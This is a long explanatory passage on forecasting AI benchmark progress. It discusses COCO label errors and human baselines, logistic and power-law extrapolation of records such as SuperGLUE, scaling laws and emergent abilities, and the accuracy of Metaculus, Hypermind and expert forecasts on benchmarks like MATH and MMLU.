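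But the ceiling depends on the classifier, which named only 86.7% of the objects correctly, so a better classifier would raise it. Because the boxes are perfect, the estimate is 78.2 at every IoU threshold. One of Zong and colleagues' detectors has already beaten that at the easiest threshold, scoring 78.5 at an IoU of 0.50, although its overall AP was only 60.7. The ceiling was a useful sign in 2019 that detectors had a long way to go, but it can't show how much room for improvement is left now.

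The overall AP also combines results that differ widely by object size and overlap threshold. DINO with a Swin backbone, which scored 58.5 without Objects365, had an AP of 74.0 on large objects and 41.5 on objects smaller in area than 32 by 32 pixels. Its AP was 77.0 at the 0.50 threshold and 64.1 at 0.75. A one-point rise in overall AP could mean that a detector finds more distant people, or that it draws slightly tighter boxes around people it already found.

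The closest thing to a human score comes from the data-labelling company Sama, which had up to 500 people at a time relabel COCO's 123,287 training and validation pictures. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues, 2023) treated one set of labels as a detector's output and scored it against the other. The original labels got an AP of 47.0 against Sama's, and Sama's got 48.3 against the originals. Most of the systems that set COCO records after 2019 score well above both figures, as would many ordinary detectors.

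The comparison with human labels does not show that those detectors are superhuman. Sama's workers had different instructions from COCO's, such as splitting up crowds and ignoring objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. Some workers deleted the existing labels for these small objects, while others left them alone. Human labels also lack confidence scores, so a doubtful box counts as much as a certain one. Borji and Iranmanesh found that their ceiling fell when they gave every box the same confidence. A fair human baseline would need people who follow COCO's own instructions and say how sure they are of each box.

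The low scores do show that a detector has to learn how COCO's workers labelled things as well as what the objects look like. Zimmermann and colleagues trained the same detector separately on each set of labels. On the original validation labels, the version trained on the originals scored 40.3 and the one trained on Sama's scored 38.4. On Sama's labels, the original version scored 39.1 and Sama's scored 40.9. The difference in labelling style therefore changed the score by nearly two points, more than several of the new methods did.

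### Correcting the labels

Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of COCO's outlines and found several recurring faults. The outlines are rough, because workers drew them as a series of straight lines, and they have no holes, so the handles of scissors are filled in. Some bananas and apples have no label, and some whole bunches have a single label. The researchers also found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines in the validation set, often with different names, such as "chair" and "couch" for the same armchair.

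COCO-ReM is a corrected version of COCO. It redraws the original object outlines using Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, and adds missing objects from another set of labels for the same pictures. The whole validation set was then checked by hand, and it now has 40,689 labelled objects instead of 36,781.

All fifty detectors tested scored higher on the corrected labels, though none had trained on them. The best gained 7.7 points, nearly as much as the box record rose from Copy-Paste to Co-DETR. The gains came mostly at IoU thresholds of 0.75 and above, where a rough outline in the original labels can make a precise prediction count as wrong.

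The rankings of some detectors also changed. A version of ViTDet had beaten a version of Mask2Former on the original labels, but Mask2Former, which draws sharper outlines, scored higher on COCO-ReM. Scores fell for 11 of the 80 object types, including scissors and dining tables, because the detectors had learned mistakes in the original labels, such as filling in the holes in scissor handles and including dishes as part of the table.

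These results are for outlines. Rough outlines probably matter less for box AP, because a box depends only on an object's outermost points. Missing and merged objects in the annotations affect both outline and box scores. For example, if the annotations leave out a banana, a detector loses precision for finding it.

Other groups have looked for errors automatically. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) describes a program that picked out 25,144 COCO labels (2.8%) for people to check. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) introduced another corrected version of COCO, called MJ-COCO. Two detectors trained on it scored 1.1 and 1.4 points higher on Sama's validation labels than the same detectors trained on the original COCO.

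### The record since 2023

Progress on the record has nearly stopped. In August 2025, *DINOv3* reported a new best score of 66.1 on the validation set, only 0.2 above Co-DETR's score on the same images. DINOv3 is a general vision model with 7 billion parameters and, despite the name, is not a new version of the DINO detector. Its developers called performance on COCO "mostly saturated" and took on a different problem, leaving the large model unchanged and training only a detector of 100 million parameters on top of it. The general model's ability to match specialized ones this way is arguably more interesting than the 0.2-point gain.

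Researchers still use COCO, but often to compare models that score far below the record. *Polyline Path Masked Attention for Vision Transformer* (2025) tested new backbones against others of similar size, with the same detector and the same initial training data. Its two main results were 47.1 and 51.1, the second 1.9 points above a leading rival. Neither would have been a record even in 2020, but because the conditions were the same, they are better evidence about the method than most of the records are. Other researchers work on speed. The aim of *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (2025) is a detector that can keep up with live video.

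## How a date or a score is predicted from earlier scores

A forecaster can predict the next record by extending the trend in past records, or by looking for something that drives the scores, such as the computing power developers use in training. They can also ask many people and combine their answers.

### Lines and S-curves

The simplest method is to extend a straight line through past records. In April 2021, Metaculus stopped taking forecasts of what the COCO record would be in February 2023. The record had risen from 57.3 in December 2020 to 58.7 in March 2021, about 0.47 points a month. Another 23 months at that pace would have taken it to 69.4, but it reached only 65.4.

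Two records are a weak basis for a trend line. Of the 1.4-point gain, 1 point came from testing the Swin detector on several copies of each picture, so the gain under equal conditions was 0.4 points. A line with that slope reaches only 61.8, so this one detail of the testing procedure changes the forecast by nearly eight points.

A straight line also has no ceiling, so it eventually passes 100. The logistic curve, which is S-shaped, avoids this:

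s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s is the score at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the date when the score is half of L. Rearranging gives

ln(s / (L − s)) = k(t − t₀).

If the ceiling is 100, the left side is the log-odds of the score. A score of 50 has log-odds of 0, 90 has 2.20 and 99 has 4.60. The S-curve becomes a straight line on this scale, so a forecaster can convert two scores, calculate the slope and extend the line. Going from 90 to 99 is a slightly larger step on this scale than going from 50 to 90, which makes sense if the last errors are the hardest to remove.

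The weak point is the ceiling, which is hard to estimate from a short series of records. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S-curve) and a straight line to records from 2020 to 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the logistic curve fits best and has a ceiling of 94%. But the three are practically tied, with goodness-of-fit scores of 25.9 for the logistic curve, 26.1 for the Gompertz curve and 27.0 for the line (lower is better). On HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve has a ceiling of 104%, which no system can reach.

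### When SuperGLUE should have reached 90

The best SuperGLUE score was 71.5 in May 2019, when the benchmark appeared. Raffel and colleagues list 84.6 as the previous best on 24 October, and their own T5 scored 88.9. With a ceiling of 100, the calculation is:

- log-odds of 71.5: ln(71.5 / 28.5) = 0.92
- log-odds of 88.9: ln(88.9 / 11.1) = 2.08
- log-odds of 90: ln(90 / 10) = 2.20

Counting from the start of May, the log-odds rose by 1.16 in 176 days, or about 0.20 a month. (Counting from the end of May gives 0.24.) At 0.20 a month, the remaining 0.12 should have taken 18 days, so the predicted date for a score of 90 is the middle of November 2019.

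Most SuperGLUE tasks have some wrong or debatable answers in the key, so a ceiling below 100 is more realistic. It changes the date less than one might expect:

| Assumed ceiling | Days from T5 to a score of 90 | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 11 November 2019 |
| 95 | 24 | 17 November 2019 |
| 92 | 38 | 1 December 2019 |
| 91 | 54 | 17 December 2019 |
| 90.1 | 149 | 21 March 2020 |
| 89.8 (the human baseline) | Never | Never |

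Google's T5+Meena was the first to score above 90. Endicott's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* dates this result to 5 January 2021, 439 days after T5's. The formula gives this date only if the ceiling is less than a thousandth of a point above 90, but the ceiling cannot be that low, because T5+Meena scored 90.2.

On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise at a constant rate, but here they rose about a twentieth as fast after October 2019 as before, so the ceiling was not the main problem. The first few months were probably unusual, because SuperGLUE's creators had picked tasks on which BERT did badly, and Facebook and Google then released models trained on far more text.

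This helps explain the 85% forecast for a SuperGLUE score of 90 by May 2020. Metaculus opened that question on 9 August 2019, shortly after RoBERTa scored 84.6. The log-odds of the record score had risen by 0.78 in about three months, and at that pace the record would have reached 90 in early October, seven months before the deadline. By the time the question closed on 30 December, T5 had brought the record within 1.1 points of 90. From then on, the record could have risen at a seventh of its average pace and still reached 90 by the deadline.

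A forecaster who gave 85% left some room for a slowdown, though in hindsight not enough. Still, it would have been hard to justify predicting such a sharp slowdown from the scores alone. The best warning was the human baseline of 89.8, because a model that only matched people would have fallen short of 90.

### How large the next record will be

Another approach is to study how much records usually improve. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) starts with speedruns, attempts to finish a video game as fast as possible, because they have long lists of records. It then applies the method to 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks.

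They measured each improvement in log-odds and found that later ones tend to be smaller. Using their average figures, the typical size of the nth improvement is

0.213 × n^(−0.573).

The first improvement on a typical benchmark is 0.21 in log-odds, and the tenth is about a quarter of that. To test the method, Erdil and Sevilla hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the earlier ones. On a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, their average error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for always predicting no change.

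SuperGLUE's third improvement would have been the one after T5. The formula gives it a typical size of 0.114, which would have raised the record from 88.9 to 89.97, so the next record would have had roughly an even chance of reaching 90. Nobody could have made exactly this forecast in 2019, because Erdil and Sevilla used results up to November 2021. But it is more cautious than the logistic curve's forecast, because it accounts for how improvements on other benchmarks had shrunk.

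The formula gives a wide range of predictions. About 95% of improvements should fall within a factor of seven of the typical size in either direction, so the record after T5 could have been from 89.1 to 94.9. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one improvement in fifty is ten times as large as recent ones. They could not tell whether improvements shrink according to this formula or faster, because even the longest series had only 13 improvements.

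The method predicts how big the next record will be, but not when someone will set it. Forecasting a date also requires a model of the time between records. On most benchmarks this time stays about the same or grows slowly, but a long gap after T5 was a large part of the reason SuperGLUE scores didn't reach 90 until 2021.

### Predicting from compute and loss

Dates are only a stand-in for whatever makes AI systems better. One of the causes is training compute, the number of calculations that developers use to train a model. More compute lowers a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability p, the loss is −ln p, averaged over a large text. Loss usually falls smoothly as compute C rises, following a formula like

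loss = E + A × C^(−α),

where E is the part that no amount of compute can remove. The forecaster fits this formula to small models, fits a second curve from loss to benchmark score, and then extends both to larger models.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (December 2020), Finnveden applied this idea to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in eight sizes. OpenAI had trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), far more than was efficient for the small models. Comparing scores with model size would therefore have understated the benefit of scaling up, so Finnveden compared them with loss.

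Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, reading and arithmetic, and rescaled the scores so that 0 was the score from guessing and 1 was the best possible result. The best possible result was often an estimate. Where a human score existed, Finnveden usually set the maximum about 5% above the human score. The categories counted equally, because otherwise arithmetic, with ten benchmarks, would have dominated the average and made its growth appear to speed up.

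Most categories improved at similar rates. Finnveden extended their trends with both straight lines and S-curves, expecting the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves to be somewhat too pessimistic. Near-perfect scores seemed to need at least a thousand times more compute, which would cost about $1 billion. More likely than not, they would come after compute increased 100,000 to a million times. Better software and cheaper hardware would lower the cost.

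Turning this into a date also requires predicting how fast compute will get cheaper and how much companies will spend on it. Finnveden noted that the price of compute had fallen tenfold every three to four years over the previous four or five decades, but only tenfold over the latest 12 years. With a fixed budget, a thousandfold increase in compute would take 9 to 12 years at the faster rate and 36 years at the slower one.

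Google's PaLM provided a test of such predictions in April 2022. Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) reports that PaLM's average across the categories was right on the S-curve trend from GPT-3. SuperGLUE was above the trend, common-sense reasoning and reading were on it, and three other categories were below. Prediction errors on individual tasks partly cancelled out in the average.

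Finnveden did not put much weight on this success. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden had to infer it from the model's size and data. Two years of better methods should also have put PaLM above a trend based on GPT-3. Researchers had since found more efficient ways to divide compute between model size and data, which implied faster progress than the original forecast.

### How well compute predicts scores

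More recent forecasts have sometimes been very accurate under controlled conditions. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts the score of a model left out of the fit. It predicts the model's loss on the correct answers to each of 17 tasks, converts loss to accuracy with an S-curve for each task, and then combines the results across tasks. The predicted score was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865.

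But the researchers had selected the tasks and trained the models in a consistent way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, had no clear trend, got worse, changed direction or suddenly jumped.

Results on the same task can also differ between experiments. BoolQ, one of SuperGLUE's tasks, showed a fairly clear trend in one set of models but none in another, because the second set covered too narrow a range of losses. On a conversational question-answering task, the training collection that looked better depended on whether Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

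Multiple-choice questions add a further difficulty because a model picks the option to which it gives the highest probability, so its accuracy also depends on the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The larger model is better at predicting the correct text, but it now gets the question wrong.

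In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks. On a set of difficult school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the other options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the link with compute further. Forecasting accuracy well therefore also requires forecasting how much probability models will give to the wrong answers.

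A record depends on the best model rather than the average one, so a curve through average models will tend to put the record too low. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar compute can have very different scores after further training, and examines what score developers could attain with a given amount of compute. That is closer to what someone forecasting a record needs to know.

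### Why some scores jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. A forecaster who had only the small models' scores would have had no trend to extend.

Tasks with many steps can produce such jumps even when a model improves steadily. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, and one mistake spoils the answer, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. In the table below, the error rate per step halves from each row to the next:

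| Error per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% |

Someone who tested only the 50-step task would see almost no change at first, and then a rise from 8% to 53%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from this kind of scoring. For example, Quanta Magazine reports that they found larger models got more and more of the digits right in addition problems. A test that counts only fully correct sums hides this progress.

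A milder version of this appears in SuperGLUE. From the smallest T5 model to the largest, the MultiRC score rose from 69.3 to 88.1 on F1 and from 26.3 to 63.3 on exact match, which gives no partial credit.

This does not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already scored three tasks with methods that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and writing words in a phonetic alphabet among the exceptions.

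A smooth measure can improve even when a model has learned nothing useful, as Du, Zeng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They discuss the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. Suppose each question has four options and the correct answers are evenly spread among them. A model that always gives the first option a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75, though neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

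Measuring individual steps, where possible, is useful for forecasting because a steady fall in the error per step can give warning of a jump in the benchmark score. The forecast will still be rough, because small mistakes in estimating that error compound over many steps. If the error is 2% per step instead of 2.5%, the success rate on 50 steps is 36% instead of 28%. Real models may also correct their own mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

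### Other benchmarks and other people

A model's results on some benchmarks can help predict its results on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For each of 27 newly released models, it predicts the remaining scores from five known ones and data from before the release, with a median error of 4.83 points. This is accurate enough to estimate roughly how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't been run on, but not to determine whether it will reach a threshold only a point or two away. The method works only for models that already exist, so it can't by itself predict next year's record.

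People whose forecasts are pooled can combine all of these methods with information that is hard to put into a formula, such as whether a company still cares about a benchmark.

This helped on SuperGLUE after scores stopped following the trend. The logistic curve from 2019 predicted that a model would reach the human baseline in early November of that year. In 2020, the people who answered Barnett's question about the baseline could see that the record score had stopped rising, and their median date was only about ten weeks too late.

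Outsiders can't check a pooled forecast step by step, as they can a curve, because the forecasters may not have explained their reasons. Combining many forecasts helps most when people make different mistakes. In 2019, the 74 people who forecast a score of 90 had to rely on the same few SuperGLUE records, so many of them probably made the same mistake about how long the rapid progress would last.

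## How accurate the forecasts were

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. One was to beat professional game testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The median forecast was a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human tester in all 57 benchmark games in March 2020. If that counts, the milestone came about a year before the researchers' 10% date.

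### Whether Agent57 met the milestone

The survey had 352 participants, but each answered a random selection of the questions, so only about 20 people saw each version of the Atari question. One group estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching the milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other estimated the chance after a given number of years. Grace reports that both groups gave a 50% chance after ten years. Their longer-term forecasts differed, with one group giving a 90% chance within 15 years and the other only 60% within 20.

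Grace considered four doubts about whether Agent57's result counted. One was whether the human scores came from professional testers. DeepMind's original paper describes a professional tester for 49 of the games, and Grace assumed that the scores for the other eight met a similar standard. Another was whether Agent57 used game-specific knowledge, and Grace thought it did not under any likely meaning of the phrase.

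The hardest question was whether success on the benchmark counted as success on "all Atari games". Of the 381 Atari 2600 games that Wikipedia listed in 2012, 123 had their own page, a single-player mode and no adult theme, were not prototypes, and ran in the research software. The benchmark includes 50 of these, picked at random. A program that can play a random 50 can probably play most of the others, unless eight years of research had produced methods that suit those particular games. The survey also counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so the milestone could be met without anyone training a program on hundreds of games.

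Grace wondered whether something else was wrong with the result, and suggested waiting a few weeks to find out. Agent57 led only narrowly in Skiing and was tested without random interference from the software, so caution was reasonable. MEME succeeded in all 57 games in 2022 with that interference switched on, which removes most of this doubt.

Grace concluded that the task was more likely feasible than not. The research organization Rethink Priorities marked the same milestone as not met when it scored the survey in February 2023. It counted only what AI systems had publicly done, a stricter test than feasibility. Grace's test seems closer to the question the researchers answered.

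The survey's answers implied that about 9 of the 32 milestones would have happened, and Rethink Priorities judged that 10 had. It also calculated a Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The surveyed researchers got 0.21. They would have got 0.26 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner.

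The disagreement about whether the Atari milestone was met affects even this average. The researchers' forecast counted as 10%, so its squared error is 0.01 if the milestone was not met and 0.81 if it was. Counting the milestone as met would raise the overall score from 0.21 to about 0.235, more than halfway to the 0.25 that results from always saying 50%. Rethink Priorities had already revised its judgments on two other milestones after readers objected.

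Hardly anyone seems to have forecast the 57-game benchmark directly. Manifold's question about Atari 100k covered all 57 games, but researchers usually report results on only 26, so a program could pass the threshold without anyone publishing the scores to prove it.

### How the log score works

Benchmark questions produce numbers, so scoring them requires more than a yes or a no. Prieto used the log score, which rewards a forecaster for having put high probability on what happened. For a numerical question, it compares the forecast with a uniform one, which treats every value in the question's range as equally likely:

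log score = log(forecast density at the result / uniform density)

Suppose a question allows COCO scores from 50 to 70. A uniform forecast gives each one-point interval a 5% chance. With natural logarithms, and probability spread evenly within each interval, other forecasts would score as follows:

| Probability on the interval containing the result | Ratio to 5% | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 2.08 |
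| 10% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | −6.21 |

Forecasters who are nearly certain and wrong can therefore lose far more than they gain by being confident and right. They also do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected log score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61. One who exaggerates and says 95% can expect −0.93. (This is the plain log score for a yes-or-no event, without the comparison to a uniform forecast.)

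The score also depends on the range the question's author chose. If the COCO question had allowed scores from 0 to 100, the uniform forecast would have given each interval 1%, and every score in the table would be 1.61 higher. Average log scores on different sets of questions are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Results of the Metaculus tournament

Of the tournament's 111 questions, 69 had clear results. On these, Prieto found that Metaculus' combined forecasts had a mean log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform guess. A score of 0.701 means the forecasters typically put one and a half to two times as much probability near the result as a uniform forecast would, depending on the base of the logarithm.

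Prieto suggests the questions may have been harder than usual, or forecasters may have put less effort into them despite the prizes. Narrow ranges could also explain part of the gap. The top forecasters and AI safety experts in Metaculus' earlier series averaged 1.766, but on only 11 numerical questions. Tournament questions with more forecasters did not score better, perhaps because every question had at least 25.

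A few confident mistakes also lowered the mean. Two questions were about how much performance buyers would get per dollar from the best graphics processor. For January 2022, the median forecast was 68.8 and the actual figure was 23.2, because a chip shortage and demand from cryptocurrency miners had raised prices. Without these two questions, the mean would have been 0.93.

Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias toward fast or slow progress. But this was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The table counts how many results fell above, inside and below the middle half of the forecast, with "above" always meaning more progress:

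| Type of question | Above | Inside | Below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark records | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Numbers of papers | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Computing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Economy | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 31 | 23 |

Of the 69 results, 31 fell inside the forecasters' 50% intervals, compared with the roughly half expected under perfect calibration. Nearly half of the benchmark records were above their intervals, but no results of any other type were. Forecasters overestimated the number of new papers on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, for example, expecting 9,581 when there were 8,066. They had apparently assumed that the exponential growth of earlier years would continue.

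Prieto sees problems with the conclusion that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. The computing questions were mostly about supercomputers that run scientific simulations rather than train AI, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about AI's economic effects since then.

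The benchmark forecasts had a mean log score of 0.79, slightly better than the other forecasts, but four questions account for almost all of it. Forecasters correctly expected the records on two of these, WikiText-103 and WikiSQL in June 2021, to barely change. The other two were about Montezuma's Revenge, where the result fell at the lower end of the allowed range, which made the score artificially high. The mean on the remaining 28 questions was 0.04, almost the same as a uniform guess would score.

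### SuperGLUE and COCO

The forecast for SuperGLUE was almost perfect, and all three for COCO were too low. These are the medians and middle halves from Metaculus' own method of combining forecasts, which differ slightly from the simpler pooled figures on its question pages:

| Record | Months ahead | Median | Middle half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, June 2021 | 4 | 90.40 | 90.31 to 90.62 | 90.40 |
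| COCO, June 2021 | 4 | 57.36 | 57.32 to 57.61 | 58.7 |
| COCO, January 2022 | 10 | 58.86 | 57.59 to 62.07 | 63.3 |
| COCO, February 2023 | 22 | 63.49 | 60.93 to 66.20 | 65.4 |

The SuperGLUE forecasters correctly expected almost no change from DeBERTa's 90.3. The COCO forecasters also expected almost no change by June 2021, but Swin raised the record to 58.7 a month after forecasting closed. Their median for June was only 1.3 points too low, while their forecast for January 2022 was 4.4 points too low. The June forecast still had a worse log score (−2.61, compared with −2.17) because the forecasters had been so confident that the record would barely change.

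Prieto found the same pattern on other image benchmarks. For an index of image-classification performance, the early forecasts were close to the eventual result, but people lowered them as weeks passed without a new record. On PASCAL-Context, which involves labelling every part of a photograph, forecasters settled near the current record, and a paper published after the deadline then reported a better result. That result fit the trend over several years. A few weeks without a new record are weak evidence that progress has stopped, since researchers often publish in bursts around conferences.

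The best of the three COCO forecasts was for the most distant date, 22 months ahead. Forecasters made it after Swin had come out, and their range was wide enough to include the result. This fits Prieto's finding that distant forecasts weren't clearly worse, though one benchmark can't show that they are better.

Metaculus resolved the January 2022 question on 22 March using DINO's score of 63.3, about two weeks after DINO's paper appeared. The record on the question's own date was Swin V2's 63.1. Measured against that score, the forecast would have been 4.2 points too low instead of 4.4. The mistake hardly affects the forecasters' accuracy, but it could have reversed the answer to a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 63.2.

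Metaculus had also opened a second version of the question, which asked for "average precision" without the word "box". Its median forecast was 56.1, below the 57.3 that Google's Copy-Paste detector had already reached. The question resolved as ambiguous, probably because it didn't specify "box" and COCO scores object outlines as well as boxes.

### Records that stopped moving

On some benchmarks the forecasters expected progress and the record did not move at all:

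| Benchmark | Earlier record | Median forecast for February 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge (game score) | 43,791 in January 2022 | About 1,484,000 | 43,791 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a text) | 90.94 in January 2022 | 91.85 | 90.94 |
| WikiSQL (turning English into database queries) | 87.8 in June 2021 | 91.6 | 87.8 |

The Montezuma's Revenge forecast was 34 times too high. Forecasters thought the record would either stay about where it was or jump to more than a million, and considered the jump more likely. This was reasonable, because a program that learns to explore the game can suddenly score far more. But after Agent57, Atari researchers turned to other goals, such as learning from less play, and a higher score on one game was no longer much of an achievement.

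The most likely explanation for SQuAD 2.0 and WikiSQL is similar. Language models improved so much between 2021 and 2023 that at least one laboratory could very likely have gained a point on SQuAD 2.0. But developers had little reason to try, because the score was already high and other researchers were focused on newer tests. The records alone can't prove this, since errors in the answer key could also have held scores down.

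Of the seven individual benchmarks with results for both January 2022 and February 2023, five had the same record on both dates. Two of the five, WikiText-103 and One Billion Word, test how well a model predicts text. The forecasters had been too pessimistic about both for January 2022, but because the records then didn't change, the 2023 results were closer to what they had predicted.

If researchers lose interest in a benchmark, its record stops rising altogether, so a forecast of the record is partly a forecast of what researchers will choose to work on. This could explain why Prieto found that when forecasts were too optimistic, they tended to be badly wrong. A result below the forecast's median was more likely to be in the lowest tenth of the forecast than in the rest of the lower half.

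### Questions due in December 2026

Several of the tournament's longest questions fall due in mid-December 2026. Two are about indexes that Metaculus defined for the tournament, *Object Detection Performance Index* and *Image Classification Performance Index*. Another is about miniImageNet, a test in which a system has to recognize a type of object after seeing a single example. The table compares the pooled forecasts with what would happen if the pace from June 2021 to February 2023 had continued:

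| Question | February 2023 | At the same pace | Median forecast | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection index | 135.3 | 166 | 188 | 162 to 220 |
| Image classification index | 128.9 | 148 | 204 | 176 to 247 |
| miniImageNet accuracy | 86.1% | 89% | 91% | 89% to 94% |

All three median forecasts require faster progress than before. The forecast in Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) requires the index to have risen about four times as fast. Forecasters could revise their answers to that question until February 2025, and Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Object Detection Performance Index* (2021) stayed open for another month. The forecasts therefore do not all date from 2021, although some forecasters may never have updated theirs.

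The miniImageNet forecast looks the most vulnerable to researchers losing interest in the benchmark. For this question, Metaculus counts only models trained without extra data, while most of the best vision systems now learn from huge collections of images. Scores are also harder to find now that Papers with Code no longer keeps its leaderboards.

### MATH and MMLU

The largest known errors in forecasts of benchmark scores came from a separate contest on Hypermind. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created the MATH benchmark, set it up in August 2021 with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters predicted the record scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022).

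For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the record was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, they predicted 57.1%, and the record was 68%. They had considered results that high very unlikely on both tests. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a test of understanding video, but slower on a test of classifying pictures altered to fool the system.

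The MATH record came from Google's Minerva model, and Google published it on the day the forecasts fell due. The forecast of 12.7% was too low, but a day earlier it would have been too high, because the record was then about 7%. The forecasters still missed how close a large jump was. They had forecast just over 50% for June 2025, and Minerva reached that level three years early.

Hypermind's software may have contributed, because it limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said the limit might have mattered for MMLU but that his MATH forecast was simply poor. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH record, with no limit on width. They gave only about a 25% chance that the record would exceed the score Minerva reached in 2022.

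The next year's forecasts were much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results. The MATH record of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. Metaculus' pooled forecasts were slightly more accurate than his. Hypermind's forecasts were again far too low on MMLU. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, when Steinhardt pointed out that combining two existing methods would probably already give 74.2%.

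Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had expected gains from larger models, further training on mathematics and better ways of prompting a model to reason in steps. Most of these gains occurred, but he had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data too. The model that set the new MATH record was also trained on less mathematical text than Minerva, a decrease he had not considered.

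Minerva may explain much of the improvement from one year to the next. People who forecast in July 2022 had just seen a benchmark record rise by more than 40 points, and they knew which methods had caused it. Some also had private information. One forecaster commented that he had stayed out of the MMLU question in another tournament because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it.

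### Experts and superforecasters

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. Participants exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts.

The superforecasters' first answers on MATH show how quickly a record can overtake a forecast. They put the 95th percentile for the 2024 record at 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had just scored. They raised their forecasts later, but not by enough. In September 2025 the organizers published the results for the first 38 of 172 questions, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The participants had given low probabilities to the AI results that actually happened:

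| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four AI benchmark questions, but still not well. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. A good general forecasting record did not make up for knowing less about AI, at least on these four questions.

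Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Predicting no change works well for many of the questions, which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, but it would have been very inaccurate for MATH scores. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

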